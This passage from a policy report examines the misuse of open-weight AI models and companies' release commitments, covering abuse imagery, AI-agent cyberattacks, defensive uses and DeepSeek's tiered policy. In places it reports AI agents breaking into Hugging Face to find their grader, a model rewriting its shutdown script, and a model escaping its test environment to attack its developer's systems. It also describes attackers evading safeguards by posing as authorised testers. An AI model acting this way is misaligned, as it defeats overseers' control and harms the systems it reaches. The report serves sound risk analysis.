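The stricter commitment would have kept a strong hacking tool out of public hands, though perhaps not for long. GLM-5.2's base was already public, although few groups could have matched Z.ai's further training. By late October, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was far ahead of Kimi K3 on Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws. Nobody has published a GLM-5.3 score on that test, but the result suggests that withholding GLM-5.3 might have given defenders about two more months to fix the flaws Z.ai had found, while Z.ai's partners kept using the hosted model.

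Z.ai would have had to withhold GLM-5.3-Flash as well to gain even that time. Flash, the smaller model, was cheaper to run, had almost five times as many downloads, and was the model that built the Chrome exploit for about $20. A commitment that covered only the company's largest model would have left Flash available to everyone.

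## Misuse recorded with open models, and their use in defence

Nobody has publicly tied GLM-5.3 to a serious attack, but harm done with other open models is well documented. The evidence is strongest for sexual images of children and of identifiable adults. Evidence of their use in hacking is growing, although some of the best-known cases involve a hosted or unidentified model. Evidence on biological misuse still comes mainly from experiments. Open models have also helped defenders, most clearly when Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in after hosted models had refused to help.

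### Sexual images of children and real adults

In October 2022, the American company Runway published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions and runs on an ordinary gaming computer. People later discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images through the links in LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train the model. Removing those images would not have been enough to prevent the model from producing such material, because a model that has learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children can combine the two.

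Runway took the model off Hugging Face in August 2024, 22 months after publishing it. It still circulates widely, according to Transformer.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. That total includes videos made with any kind of tool and depends on where the charity's analysts looked, so it can't show how many came from open models. But the charity had warned in 2023 that offenders could legally download everything they needed to make as many images as they wanted offline, where no company would see them.

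For adults, the link to published weights is more direct. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable versions of image models, each fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Users had downloaded these versions nearly 15 million times, and almost all of the versions depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a home computer. Some users probably wanted harmless pictures, but the numbers support Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement that open models had added considerably to this risk.

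This kind of harm is also easier to document than hacking. The image is itself evidence that someone used AI, but the victim of a break-in usually can't tell whether the attacker did. The smaller number of known hacking cases therefore doesn't mean that hackers have used open models less.

### Which models hackers used

Investigators need to know which model the attackers used and whether they ran it themselves before counting a cyberattack as misuse of published weights. Only one of three campaigns that drew attention in 2026 seems to meet both conditions.

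| Campaign | Confirmed damage | Model | What investigators recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's government, July | 85 compromised accounts and at least 2,564 stolen personnel records | Unknown | The software that coordinated the AI agents, and records of their work |
| One operator in Zhuhai, China | Data stolen from three organisations, without the AI agent's help | DeepSeek, through the company's own API | The operator's logs and settings |
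| South Korean financial firms, September and October | Breaches at seven institutions | Mid-tier open-weight models | Settings and session histories from the hacking tool |

The Israeli security firm Dream discovered the Taiwan operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Over four days, as many as eight AI agents at a time mapped government systems and guessed passwords. When an approach failed, they searched public sources for another. They also scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack and described it as a mix of conventional hacking and AI agents. The ministry also said the affected bodies had successfully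 handled it, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

CyberScoop reported that the hackers used open-source AI models, but the open-source components it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are programs that give a model tools and divide work among several agents. Both can run with a hosted model. Exploring ChatGPT (2026), in *Farming The Mainframe*, points out that Dream recovered only the structure around the model, and that nobody knows which model it was.

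The attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised security test. They would have had little reason to do this if they had already removed the model's refusals, so they were probably using a hosted model or an unmodified open one. The attack is good evidence of what AI agents can do, but it can't be counted as misuse of open weights.

In the Zhuhai case, the AI agent accidentally exposed the operator's whole workspace by starting a file server in the wrong folder, according to a July 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The exposed files showed that the operator mainly used DeepSeek. In one session, the agent found 84 installations of a program with a known flaw, failed to break into any of them, and then looked for a more widely used program. It found one with more than 25,000 installations in China, checked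 a small sample, and failed again because the vulnerable forms required a login.

DeepSeek publishes its weights, but this operator sent requests to DeepSeek's own servers, so keeping the weights private would not have solved the problem, which was a permissive hosted service. The company could have monitored the account and closed it, much as OpenAI did with an account it linked to the same campaign. Unit 42 thinks the operator chose DeepSeek because it had the fewest safeguards.

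AI had allowed Chinese state-sponsored hackers to more than double the number of attacks they launched, according to an August Bloomberg report cited in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AI is assisting cyberattacks*. Taiwanese researchers said the groups mostly used DeepSeek, which was cheap and refused relatively few malicious requests, though some had also succeeded with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Groups could download DeepSeek's weights to keep their activity out of the company's logs, but the newsletter gives no figure for how many did.

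The South Korean breaches are stronger evidence. The attackers used ARTEX, a free hacking tool released in July 2026 that coordinates several AI agents and works with whichever language model its user connects. Vehent (2026) reports in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that they paired it with mid-tier open-weight models and needed no previously unknown software flaws. They found poorly protected services that returned sensitive data, then sent the same kind of query in bulk. On 21 October, Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state had also used ARTEX in a compromise of software from the IT company ConnectWise.

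Vehent points out that no provider could have ended these attacks by closing an account, but the security company CrowdStrike still identified ARTEX from files it recovered from the operators' servers. Such files can help investigators after an attack, but only if they find the servers.

ARTEX's author withdrew the tool on 8 October. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) reports an FBI warning that modified copies and a paid edition were still in use in late November. One copy contained a backdoor. ARTEX is a program rather than a model, but its withdrawal, like Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, left existing copies available.

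The recorded cases are probably only some of the total, because misuse is hard to trace to a particular open model. De Gregorio (2025) notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that users can switch off any identifying marks in a model's output. In December 2025, Transformer wrote that there were few concrete examples of serious harm from DeepSeek's models. More cases are now on record, but attackers also misuse closed models. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Google's researchers found attackers using both commercial and open-weight models, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a largely automated operation that used Claude.

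### Experiments in biology

The most relevant trial in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models while attempting tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

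In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without AI. That is about four people compared with five, and the difference was not statistically significant. But with so few successes, the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance.

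The result suggests, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did, that a model's high scores on written biology questions don't translate directly into laboratory skill. It is much weaker evidence about the models people can download in late 2026. The trial used models from mid-2025, and open models, which lag by a few months, have since passed them in general ability. Newer models may be better at noticing a beginner's mistakes, but they may also run into the same obstacle if beginners lack hands-on practice. Settling this would require another laboratory trial with current models.

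Biological design models, which generate or analyse proteins and DNA, carry a different risk. They are mostly useful to people who already have some training. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used openly available tools to redesign known harmful proteins on a computer. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests for dangerous sequences, and some of their screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. The researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. With the fix, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

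The team did not make the proteins, so the study can't show how many would have been harmful. But it shows that defenders can sometimes close a gap that open models create, if they find it first and the companies involved install the fix.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part, according to the Center for AI Safety, and they were looking for information about the system that graded their tests. OpenAI had not intended this. The agents reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it distributes to the public.

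Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models helped detect the intrusion by sorting real warnings from routine noise. The security team then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the team first tried Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the hosted models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

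The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers. It used the model to reconstruct the order of events, work out which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The open model let Hugging Face's security team avoid refusals and keep its data private, but only the privacy required published weights. A provider could have avoided the refusals by vetting the team in advance, as OpenAI does in its trusted-access programme. Hugging Face would still have had to send its stolen credentials and the details of an active break-in to another company, whereas running GLM-5.2 privately kept them on its own servers. Vetting also takes time that a company doesn't have during an attack, so Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

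Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used the incident to call for "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But Hugging Face's account of the refusals is believable, since Anthropic itself says that Fable's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

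David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made a related claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He made the claim in a post opposing limits on open models, and it is much less detailed than Hugging Face's account.

GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models but still good enough for this work, because reading a long log carefully requires less skill than inventing a new attack. Defenders can therefore get much of the benefit from open models well short of the frontier, as the attackers in South Korea did.

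### Private data and safety research

Many organisations have defensive work that they would rather not send to an outside company. A bank could fine-tune an open model on its own network records to recognise unusual activity, and a software company could use one to search its unreleased code for flaws. De Gregorio lists threat detection, automated response to break-ins and code analysis among the defensive uses of AI. But these systems need large amounts of good data, attackers can design malicious software to fool them, and false alarms can overwhelm the people who check them.

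The public record of defensive use is thin, partly because companies rarely announce attacks that failed. Developers' own figures are an imperfect substitute. Axios reports that Z.ai's count of software flaws includes some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The count covers flaws discovered, whether or not they were repaired.

Open weights have a clearer record in safety research. A researcher who has the weights, rather than only API access, can examine the numbers passing between a model's layers, change some of them, and see whether its answer changes. Experiments of this kind showed how shallow refusal training is. Researchers can also retrain one copy of a model and compare it with an unchanged copy, so that any difference must come from the retraining.

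Published weights also stay the same, so other researchers can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a provider may update or retire a hosted one. Researchers don't need the developer's permission either, which matters when the results might embarrass the developer. Because the developers had published the protected models, Qi and colleagues could show that two well-known safeguards failed. Publication also allowed CAISI to test GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

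Much of this research doesn't require the most capable models. *Deep Ignorance* and *TamperBench*, for example, used small ones. The research value of a new release should be judged like its marginal risk, by comparing the release with what researchers can already download. A small model trained in an unusual way may add more than a large one that resembles its predecessors. But some behaviour, such as recognising that a task is a safety test, appears only in strong models, so researchers also need access to recent ones. Controlled access for vetted researchers is only a partial substitute for publishing the weights, because the developer decides who can check its work.

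### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain more

The Center for AI Safety argues that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders, because a large network has many weaknesses and an attacker needs only one. Attackers can also search thousands of organisations for the same weakness at once, while each organisation has to fix its own machines.

Cheap automation makes this worse by changing which targets are worth attacking. An attacker who wants money will go after a target if

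$$p \times V > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ is what a success is worth to the attacker, and $c$ is the cost of trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a small business would be worth $20,000 and works 2 percent of the time. The expected gain is $400. If an attempt takes $2,000 of a skilled person's time, nobody will bother. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $50, every such business becomes a target.

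Their small size may already have stopped protecting American water utilities. Each serves a fairly small area, so attacking them one by one used to take more work than it was worth. The Center for AI Safety reports that attackers hit more than 100 of them in July 2026, though it is unclear how many of those attacks involved AI. Attackers with political aims may also put more work into an attack than a criminal would think worthwhile.

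The same formula shows how modest defences can help. If the small business improves its security enough to cut the attack's chance of success from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the expected gain falls to $40, less than the attack's $50 cost. The 2026 cases suggest that basic improvements can reduce the chance of success this way. In Taiwan, the agents relied on weak passwords and badly configured login systems, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, and in the Zhuhai case an ordinary login requirement stopped them.

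How quickly attackers and defenders can act also matters. In an extortion campaign that Tenable describes, an AI agent diagnosed and corrected a failed step within 31 seconds. Users of a modern browser, which updates itself, can receive a fix within days, but a water utility with one part-time technician may take months. The same open model could therefore help the browser's users, because its supplier can use the model to find and fix flaws, while making the utility less safe.

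Neither attackers nor defenders consistently have the advantage in computing power. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 because it already had suitable servers, but a criminal group could also run it by renting eight chips. A small hospital probably has neither the chips nor anyone to interpret the results. Defenders have advantages that attackers usually lack, including their own source code, full records of their networks and, for some, early access to stronger closed models. Open weights matter most to defenders outside those early-access programmes, including those in countries that an American order could cut off from closed models, as happened with Fable in June.

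For sexual images, defensive use hardly offsets misuse, because a defender gains almost nothing from having the same model. A software company can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, and a DNA supplier can refuse an order, but platforms can usually delete a fake image of a real person only after other people have seen it, and anyone who saved a copy can post it again.

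## Company commitments that cover the publication of weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to judge whether the release will help attackers more than defenders, because it cannot reverse the decision afterwards. Few companies have publicly committed to a way of making that judgement. DeepSeek went further than most on 3 December 2026, with a policy that sets separate conditions for publishing weights. The policy is an advance, but its main test compares each new model with models already available, and DeepSeek decides whether a model passes.

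### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at the second international AI summit, in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that signed them agreed to identify dangerous abilities in advance and to plan what they would do if a model reached those abilities. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the commitments as voluntary, industry-led and not a replacement for regulation.

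Signatories promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them. Each would set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below the thresholds, it would, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy that model. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

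The commitments contain no separate rule for open-weight models and mention weights only in relation to protecting unreleased ones. But publishing a model's weights makes it available to more people, with fewer controls, than offering it through an API, so publication should presumably count as deployment too. On the natural reading, a company that cannot keep the risk from a downloaded copy below its threshold has promised not to publish the weights. However, the wording does not stop a company from assessing the hosted version, with all its filters, and then publishing the weights based on that assessment.

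Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first, and four joined later. Several of them, including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, publish the weights of at least some of their models. Z.ai signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, and the Chinese developer MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign, so the commitments never covered many of the strongest open models of 2026.

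Z.ai signed the commitments, but it still published GLM-5.3 eighteen months after the Paris deadline without a public framework for handling such a model.

### What a commitment needs when the weights are public

A safety framework usually allows a release if safeguards reduce the model's risk to an acceptable level. The assessed risk of the same model can differ greatly depending on which safeguards the company counts.

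Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without any safeguards has a risk of 100 points and the company's limit is 10. On the hosted version, refusal training prevents 40 percent of the harm, classifiers stop 90 percent of what is left, and monitoring and bans halve the remainder:

$$100 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 3$$

The hosted model is well within the limit. Anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out the classifiers and the monitoring, which raises the risk to 60. An attacker who also removes the refusals by fine-tuning brings it back to 100, ten times the limit. A company that used the hosted model's figure to justify publishing the weights would be counting protections that users can remove.

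The table shows how the main clauses of a framework would have to change.

| Clause | Typical form for a hosted model | Form for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | The company counts every protection on its service | It counts only protections inside the weights, and only as far as they survived tampering in tests |
| Tests | It tests the version that customers will use | It tests the most dangerous version an attacker could make |
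| Decision | It approves the launch, and can reverse it | It approves publication separately, after all the tests are finished |
| Threshold | The measured ability must be below the limit | The measured ability must be below the limit by a stated margin |
| After release | It monitors accounts, patches the model and can withdraw it | It looks for altered copies, retests the weights as methods improve, and warns defenders |

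The safeguards clause can give credit for some protections in the weights. A company that filtered its training data could claim some credit if it reported how much fine-tuning the model withstood and what the same attack would cost someone else. A company that only states that its model has had extra safety training should get very little credit, because refusals are so easy to remove.

The decision to publish weights needs its own approval because the evidence that justifies a hosted launch may be too weak to justify publication. A provider that misjudges a hosted model can tighten the filters the next day, but it can't recall published weights. When Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, it promised to release the weights by a particular date, so withholding them after a bad test result would have meant breaking a promise to its customers. A company can avoid this by announcing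 the conditions for publication first and setting a date only after the model has met them.

The margin allows for attackers who do better than the company's testers and for later advances in training, like the one that turned GLM-5.2's public base into GLM-5.3.

A developer's duties after release are weaker than a hosted provider's, but they still have some value. A developer that learns its old model has become dangerous can warn software maintainers, DNA suppliers or the companies that host the weights. The framework should name the people responsible for these duties and set how long they will hold them, because the staff who built the model will probably have moved on to the next one.

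### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on "systemic risk". According to ChinaTechNews, the summary came out about a week after Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the policy has been described as China's first of its kind designed specifically for open-weight models.

DeepSeek begins by restating its commitment to publishing weights. It argues that open models speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves, and let users keep their data on their own machines. 程 also reports DeepSeek's argument that society would depend less on any single provider if defenders could adapt open models as well as use closed ones.

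The company approves hosted access and publication of the weights separately, so a model that is safe enough for the API doesn't automatically qualify for download. The company looks at four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

In each area, testers assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that channel reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example that a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. The distinction between capability and tendency is useful for assessing loss of control, but it matters less for misuse of published weights, because an attacker can train the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

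The third question addresses the mistake in the invented example above. A filter on DeepSeek's servers can be a reason to allow hosted access but not to publish the weights, so DeepSeek requires tests without those filters for every model it proposes to publish.

DeepSeek then compares the model with open-weight models that people can already download and with leading closed models available through an API. The comparison places the model in one of three tiers.

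| Tier | How the model compares in an area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against the company's red lines, strict use of safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by its ethics committee |
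| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, recorded internally, and approval by the committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. At L2, the company says it will favour safeguards that keep working after release. This is close to the safeguards clause that published weights need, but DeepSeek does not rule out counting weaker safeguards.

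The policy also covers small increases in risk that add up. For each harm, DeepSeek records its severity and likelihood, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much risk the new model adds, and how much has accumulated. Many companies consider only what the new model adds. The written total gives DeepSeek's staff a reason to object to a release that looks harmless by itself, although the published accounts of the policy mention no limit on that total.

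DeepSeek has promised not to go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Its options include pausing the release, substituting another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### The committee and the public record

DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve the publication of any model rated L2 or L3. The committee has at least seven members, with one chair and two deputies. Its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate a model's safety to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release.

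The separation should make it harder for a product manager to alter an inconvenient test result. It helps less when the results are ambiguous, because the committee that interprets them includes the product and model teams. Including those teams is reasonable because they know things that a safety specialist may not, but they also want their model released. The published accounts do not describe any outside expert having a vote or a veto.

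DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose release. The card will confirm that the company completed the evaluation, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any from outside testers), and give the reasons for publishing. Many open-weight developers disclose much less. However, DeepSeek does not promise to publish the full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin, so readers would learn that the company found a margin but might not learn its size or how the company estimated it.

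DeepSeek's duties after a release are mostly passive. It will follow public reports and research about the model, take complaints through a published contact address, and cover the policy's harms in its licence and terms of use. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the tiers as applying to models that DeepSeek has developed but not yet released. A published model apparently would not go through the process again if somebody found a way to make it much better at hacking.

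### A model that is L1 in biology and L3 in hacking

DeepSeek assigns the tiers separately for each area of risk, not by a model's overall benchmark ranking, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms. The table uses invented scores on tests of dangerous ability to show why this matters. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers, so a real decision would be less clear-cut than this example.

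| Area of risk | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 40 | 52 | 70 | L1 |
| Hacking | 75 | 60 | 74 | L3 |
| Manipulation | 48 | 50 | 63 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 54 | 66 | L1 |
| Average | 53 | 54 | 68 | |

On average, the new model is slightly weaker than the strongest open model, so a policy based on averages would treat it as L1. DeepSeek's policy would instead stop the release because of the hacking score, unless the company could show a safety margin. The low biology score would not offset the hacking score.

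Suppose the experts decide that a hacking score of 90 would cross the red line. They add 5 points for abilities their testers missed and 12 for later improvements in training, which raises the model's score from 75 to 92. That leaves no margin below 90, so DeepSeek cannot publish the weights. The company could still offer the model through its API, with filters on hacking requests, if API access passed a separate review.

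DeepSeek could also retrain the model without material on cyberattacks, as Moonshot did. If the hacking score fell to 62, the model would still beat the strongest open model, but it would now be L2. With the same allowances, its score would reach 79, well below the red line, and the committee could reasonably approve it. The model might lose some ordinary programming skill as a result of the retraining.

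The company can also wait. Suppose that a year later the strongest open model scores 78 and the best closed one 95. The original model still scores 75 and still has no margin below the red line, but it is now L1, and L1 models don't need a red-line analysis. The rule that blocked its release a year earlier would no longer apply, though DeepSeek might still withhold it because of the standard evaluation or the record of accumulated risk.

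### How much the policy would restrain DeepSeek

The example shows the problem with a moving baseline, which would soon affect decisions. Closed models have already overtaken Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered in April 2026 to be too dangerous for general release. An open model that matched Mythos Preview in December would therefore be L2 in hacking at most, and L1 if another open model had already passed Mythos Preview.

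L3 may also rarely apply. Open models usually trail closed ones by a few months, so most of DeepSeek's releases are likely to fall into the lower tiers. As 程 describes the policy, only L3 models need a documented margin. For an L2 model, DeepSeek has to compare the risk with its red lines and judge it acceptable, but it could publish a model whose risk was just below a red line.

Concordia AI's assessment found the dangerous abilities of DeepSeek's V4-Pro weaker than those of the best open models in every area it tested. On that evidence, the model would have been L1 throughout, and DeepSeek could have published it without a red-line analysis or a committee vote. This would probably have been reasonable for hacking and biology. It is less reassuring for loss of control, given how often the same model rewrote its shutdown script when it ran without guardrails. DeepSeek does test for such tendencies,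 but comparing a model with others is a poor way to judge whether a tendency is acceptable, because all of them might share it.

The choice of test can also decide the tier. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the two closed models in its comparison at triggering known software flaws, which would make it L3 in hacking. On both tests of exploiting flaws, it was far behind them but ahead of Kimi K3, which would make it L2. The exploitation tests are the better guide to danger, but a company could defend either choice, and under DeepSeek's policy only one of the two tiers requires a documented margin. Using the highest tier that any serious test supports would prevent a company from picking whichever test gives the more convenient tier.

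One likely source of error could instead place DeepSeek's model in too high a tier. DeepSeek can run its own model without filters but has to test its rivals' closed models through their APIs, where refusals may lower their scores and make its own model look stronger by comparison. This error is better than placing the model too low, because nobody can undo the release.

Nobody outside DeepSeek enforces the policy, and the company can revise it. 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether AI companies will keep their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests. A competitor's launch would put the committee under that kind of pressure.

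Outsiders can download open weights and run the tests themselves, which they can't do with closed models. If DeepSeek's model card described a model as weaker at hacking than existing open models, CAISI or a university group could compare them within days. That would be too late to stop the release, but an inaccurate card would make the company's next one harder to believe. This check works only for claims that the card states precisely, so outside testers can't check a safety margin that the company hasn't published.

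### The red lines behind the policy

DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, a joint publication of Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. They published the first version in July 2025. It distinguishes red lines, which mark intolerable risk, from yellow lines, which give early warning.

These lines divide models into three zones. A developer can deploy a model in the green zone normally and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards, and the developer should control how people use it. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend its development, deployment or both. When the Shanghai laboratory applied the first version to leading models in 2025, it placed all of them in the green and yellow zones.

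Under the first version, whether a model crosses a line depends on what it can do, who uses it and in what setting. A hosted provider can influence all three. For example, it might let a vetted security company use a strong hacking model on a test network and refuse everyone else. A developer that publishes weights controls only what the model can do, so it has to assume that the most dangerous plausible user will run the model in the most dangerous plausible setting.

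The yellow zone is therefore the difficult one for open-weight developers. A hosted provider can keep a yellow-zone model available under controls that make the deployment acceptable, but publishing the weights removes those controls. A developer applying the framework strictly should treat yellow as a reason not to publish unless the safeguards in the weights are durable. DeepSeek's L2 tier is more permissive because it allows publication after further analysis and approval.

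Red lines are also the only fixed part of DeepSeek's policy. The tiers change whenever somebody releases a stronger model, but a red line defined by a particular harm, such as enabling a novice to make a known pathogen, need not change. The policy would be considerably stronger if DeepSeek compared every model, including those in L1, with the red lines. This would add little work, because most weak models would pass quickly, and it would remove the loophole for models that are dangerous but less so than their competitors.

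Concordia AI helped write the red lines, assessed V4-Pro for a fee, and worked on Z.ai's risk framework. This gives it unusual knowledge of how Chinese open-weight developers work. It would be better if other organisations could also check how DeepSeek applies the red lines, since its paid assessor helped write them.

### What other developers have promised

The other developers' promises are shorter or were not written mainly for public weights. The table compares the conditions that five companies have stated or applied, and what would clearly violate them.

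| Developer | Condition for publishing weights | What would clearly break it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | An L3 model needs a documented safety margin | Publishing an L3 model without one, though outsiders may be unable to tell |
| OpenAI | For gpt-oss, it checked that the model stayed below its "High" thresholds after further training | Publishing a model that such training could bring to High |
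| Meta | The model must meet the release thresholds in its framework | Publishing a model that exceeds them |
| Moonshot | It aims not to extend the furthest frontier of hacking ability | Publishing a model that is better at hacking than any other |
| MiniMax | For its M4 model, internal and outside safety evaluations come first | Publishing M4's weights before the evaluations are finished |

OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss is the closest of these to a proper test for public weights, because the company judged the model by what an attacker could turn it into. But OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without them. On a hosted service, OpenAI could restore the safeguards once the competitor added its own. It could not do this after publishing the weights, so it should exclude open-weight releases from the exception.

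Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and would stop developing one that reached "critical", unless it could reduce the risk. The framework treats release as a single decision, which suited Meta when it published most of its leading models. Meta now keeps some models closed, so it needs to show that it judged an open model such as Muse Spark Open without relying on protections that only its hosted models have.

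Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps its stronger Gemini models hosted. Its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* links dangerous abilities to levels of security against theft of the weights. If an ability is so dangerous that the weights must be kept from thieves, Google cannot consistently publish those weights. Stating this outright would turn the security rule into a commitment on open release. Mistral's main detailed commitment is to a European code of practice, which belongs in a discussion of the law.

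When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it did not want its published weights to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company filtered the training text and removed cyber-related material from its reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

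Those steps went further than the stated aim required. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, Moonshot could meet that aim and still publish almost any model short of the world's most capable at hacking. Under DeepSeek's tiers, K3.1 Pro would probably be L1 in hacking because it scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test. The version with the cyberattack material scored above V4.1-Flash and would have been at least L2, so removing the material could have let Moonshot avoid the stricter review. A tiered policy should influence developers in this way, though the gain in safety here was modest.

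Z.ai can draw on the detailed advice in Tse and colleagues' framework, but outsiders could not hold the company to that advice unless it publicly promised to follow it. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that Alibaba has also announced new restrictions meant to curb misuse, but gives no details of when those restrictions would stop a release.

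Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results for particular models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the American research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The researchers could match safety results published by the developer to 31 of those models, and only nine of the 31 had them by launch day.

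The figures don't show that 96 percent of the models went untested, because companies may have run tests that they kept private. Many of the 857 were also probably minor or older models that posed little danger. But a commitment to test before release is of little use to outsiders if the company publishes the results after release or not at all. DeepSeek, one of the nine developers, has promised to summarise the results in each model card, which would be an obvious improvement if it does so.

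### Releases that companies delayed

Safety testing has sometimes delayed the publication of weights. In July 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's open-weight release a few days before the planned launch, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were published. The company published gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks late. It also published the results of its worst-case tests, so outsiders could see what evidence it had used.

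Z.ai's eleven-day delay with GLM-5.3 was shorter, and it was less informative because Z.ai had not said beforehand what result would lead it to keep the weights private.

The most recent case is MiniMax's M4, a model with 2.74 trillion weights that the company describes as the most intelligent it has trained. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, the company opened hosted access on 3 December 2026 but held back the weights until it and outside testers had finished their safety evaluations. It hoped the evaluations would take weeks, but did not set a date for releasing the weights. This is a better order than Moonshot's, because the testers can ask for more time without making the company miss a deadline.

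MiniMax has good reason to be careful with M4. Ma reports that, in the company's own tests and training, the model broke modern encryption schemes that nobody had reported breaking before. It also found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software, and combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened those systems in response.

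MiniMax says it reduced some of these abilities in the public version and will give a separate cyber edition only to a limited group of approved research institutions in China. Whether this protects anyone after publication depends on how the company reduced them. If the two editions share most of their training and MiniMax suppressed the hacking skills at the end, an attacker with the weights may be able to recover those skills with a little fine-tuning. The outside testers should have the weights, and enough computing power to attempt this, before MiniMax decides whether to publish them. The company has not said publicly what result would make it keep the weights private.

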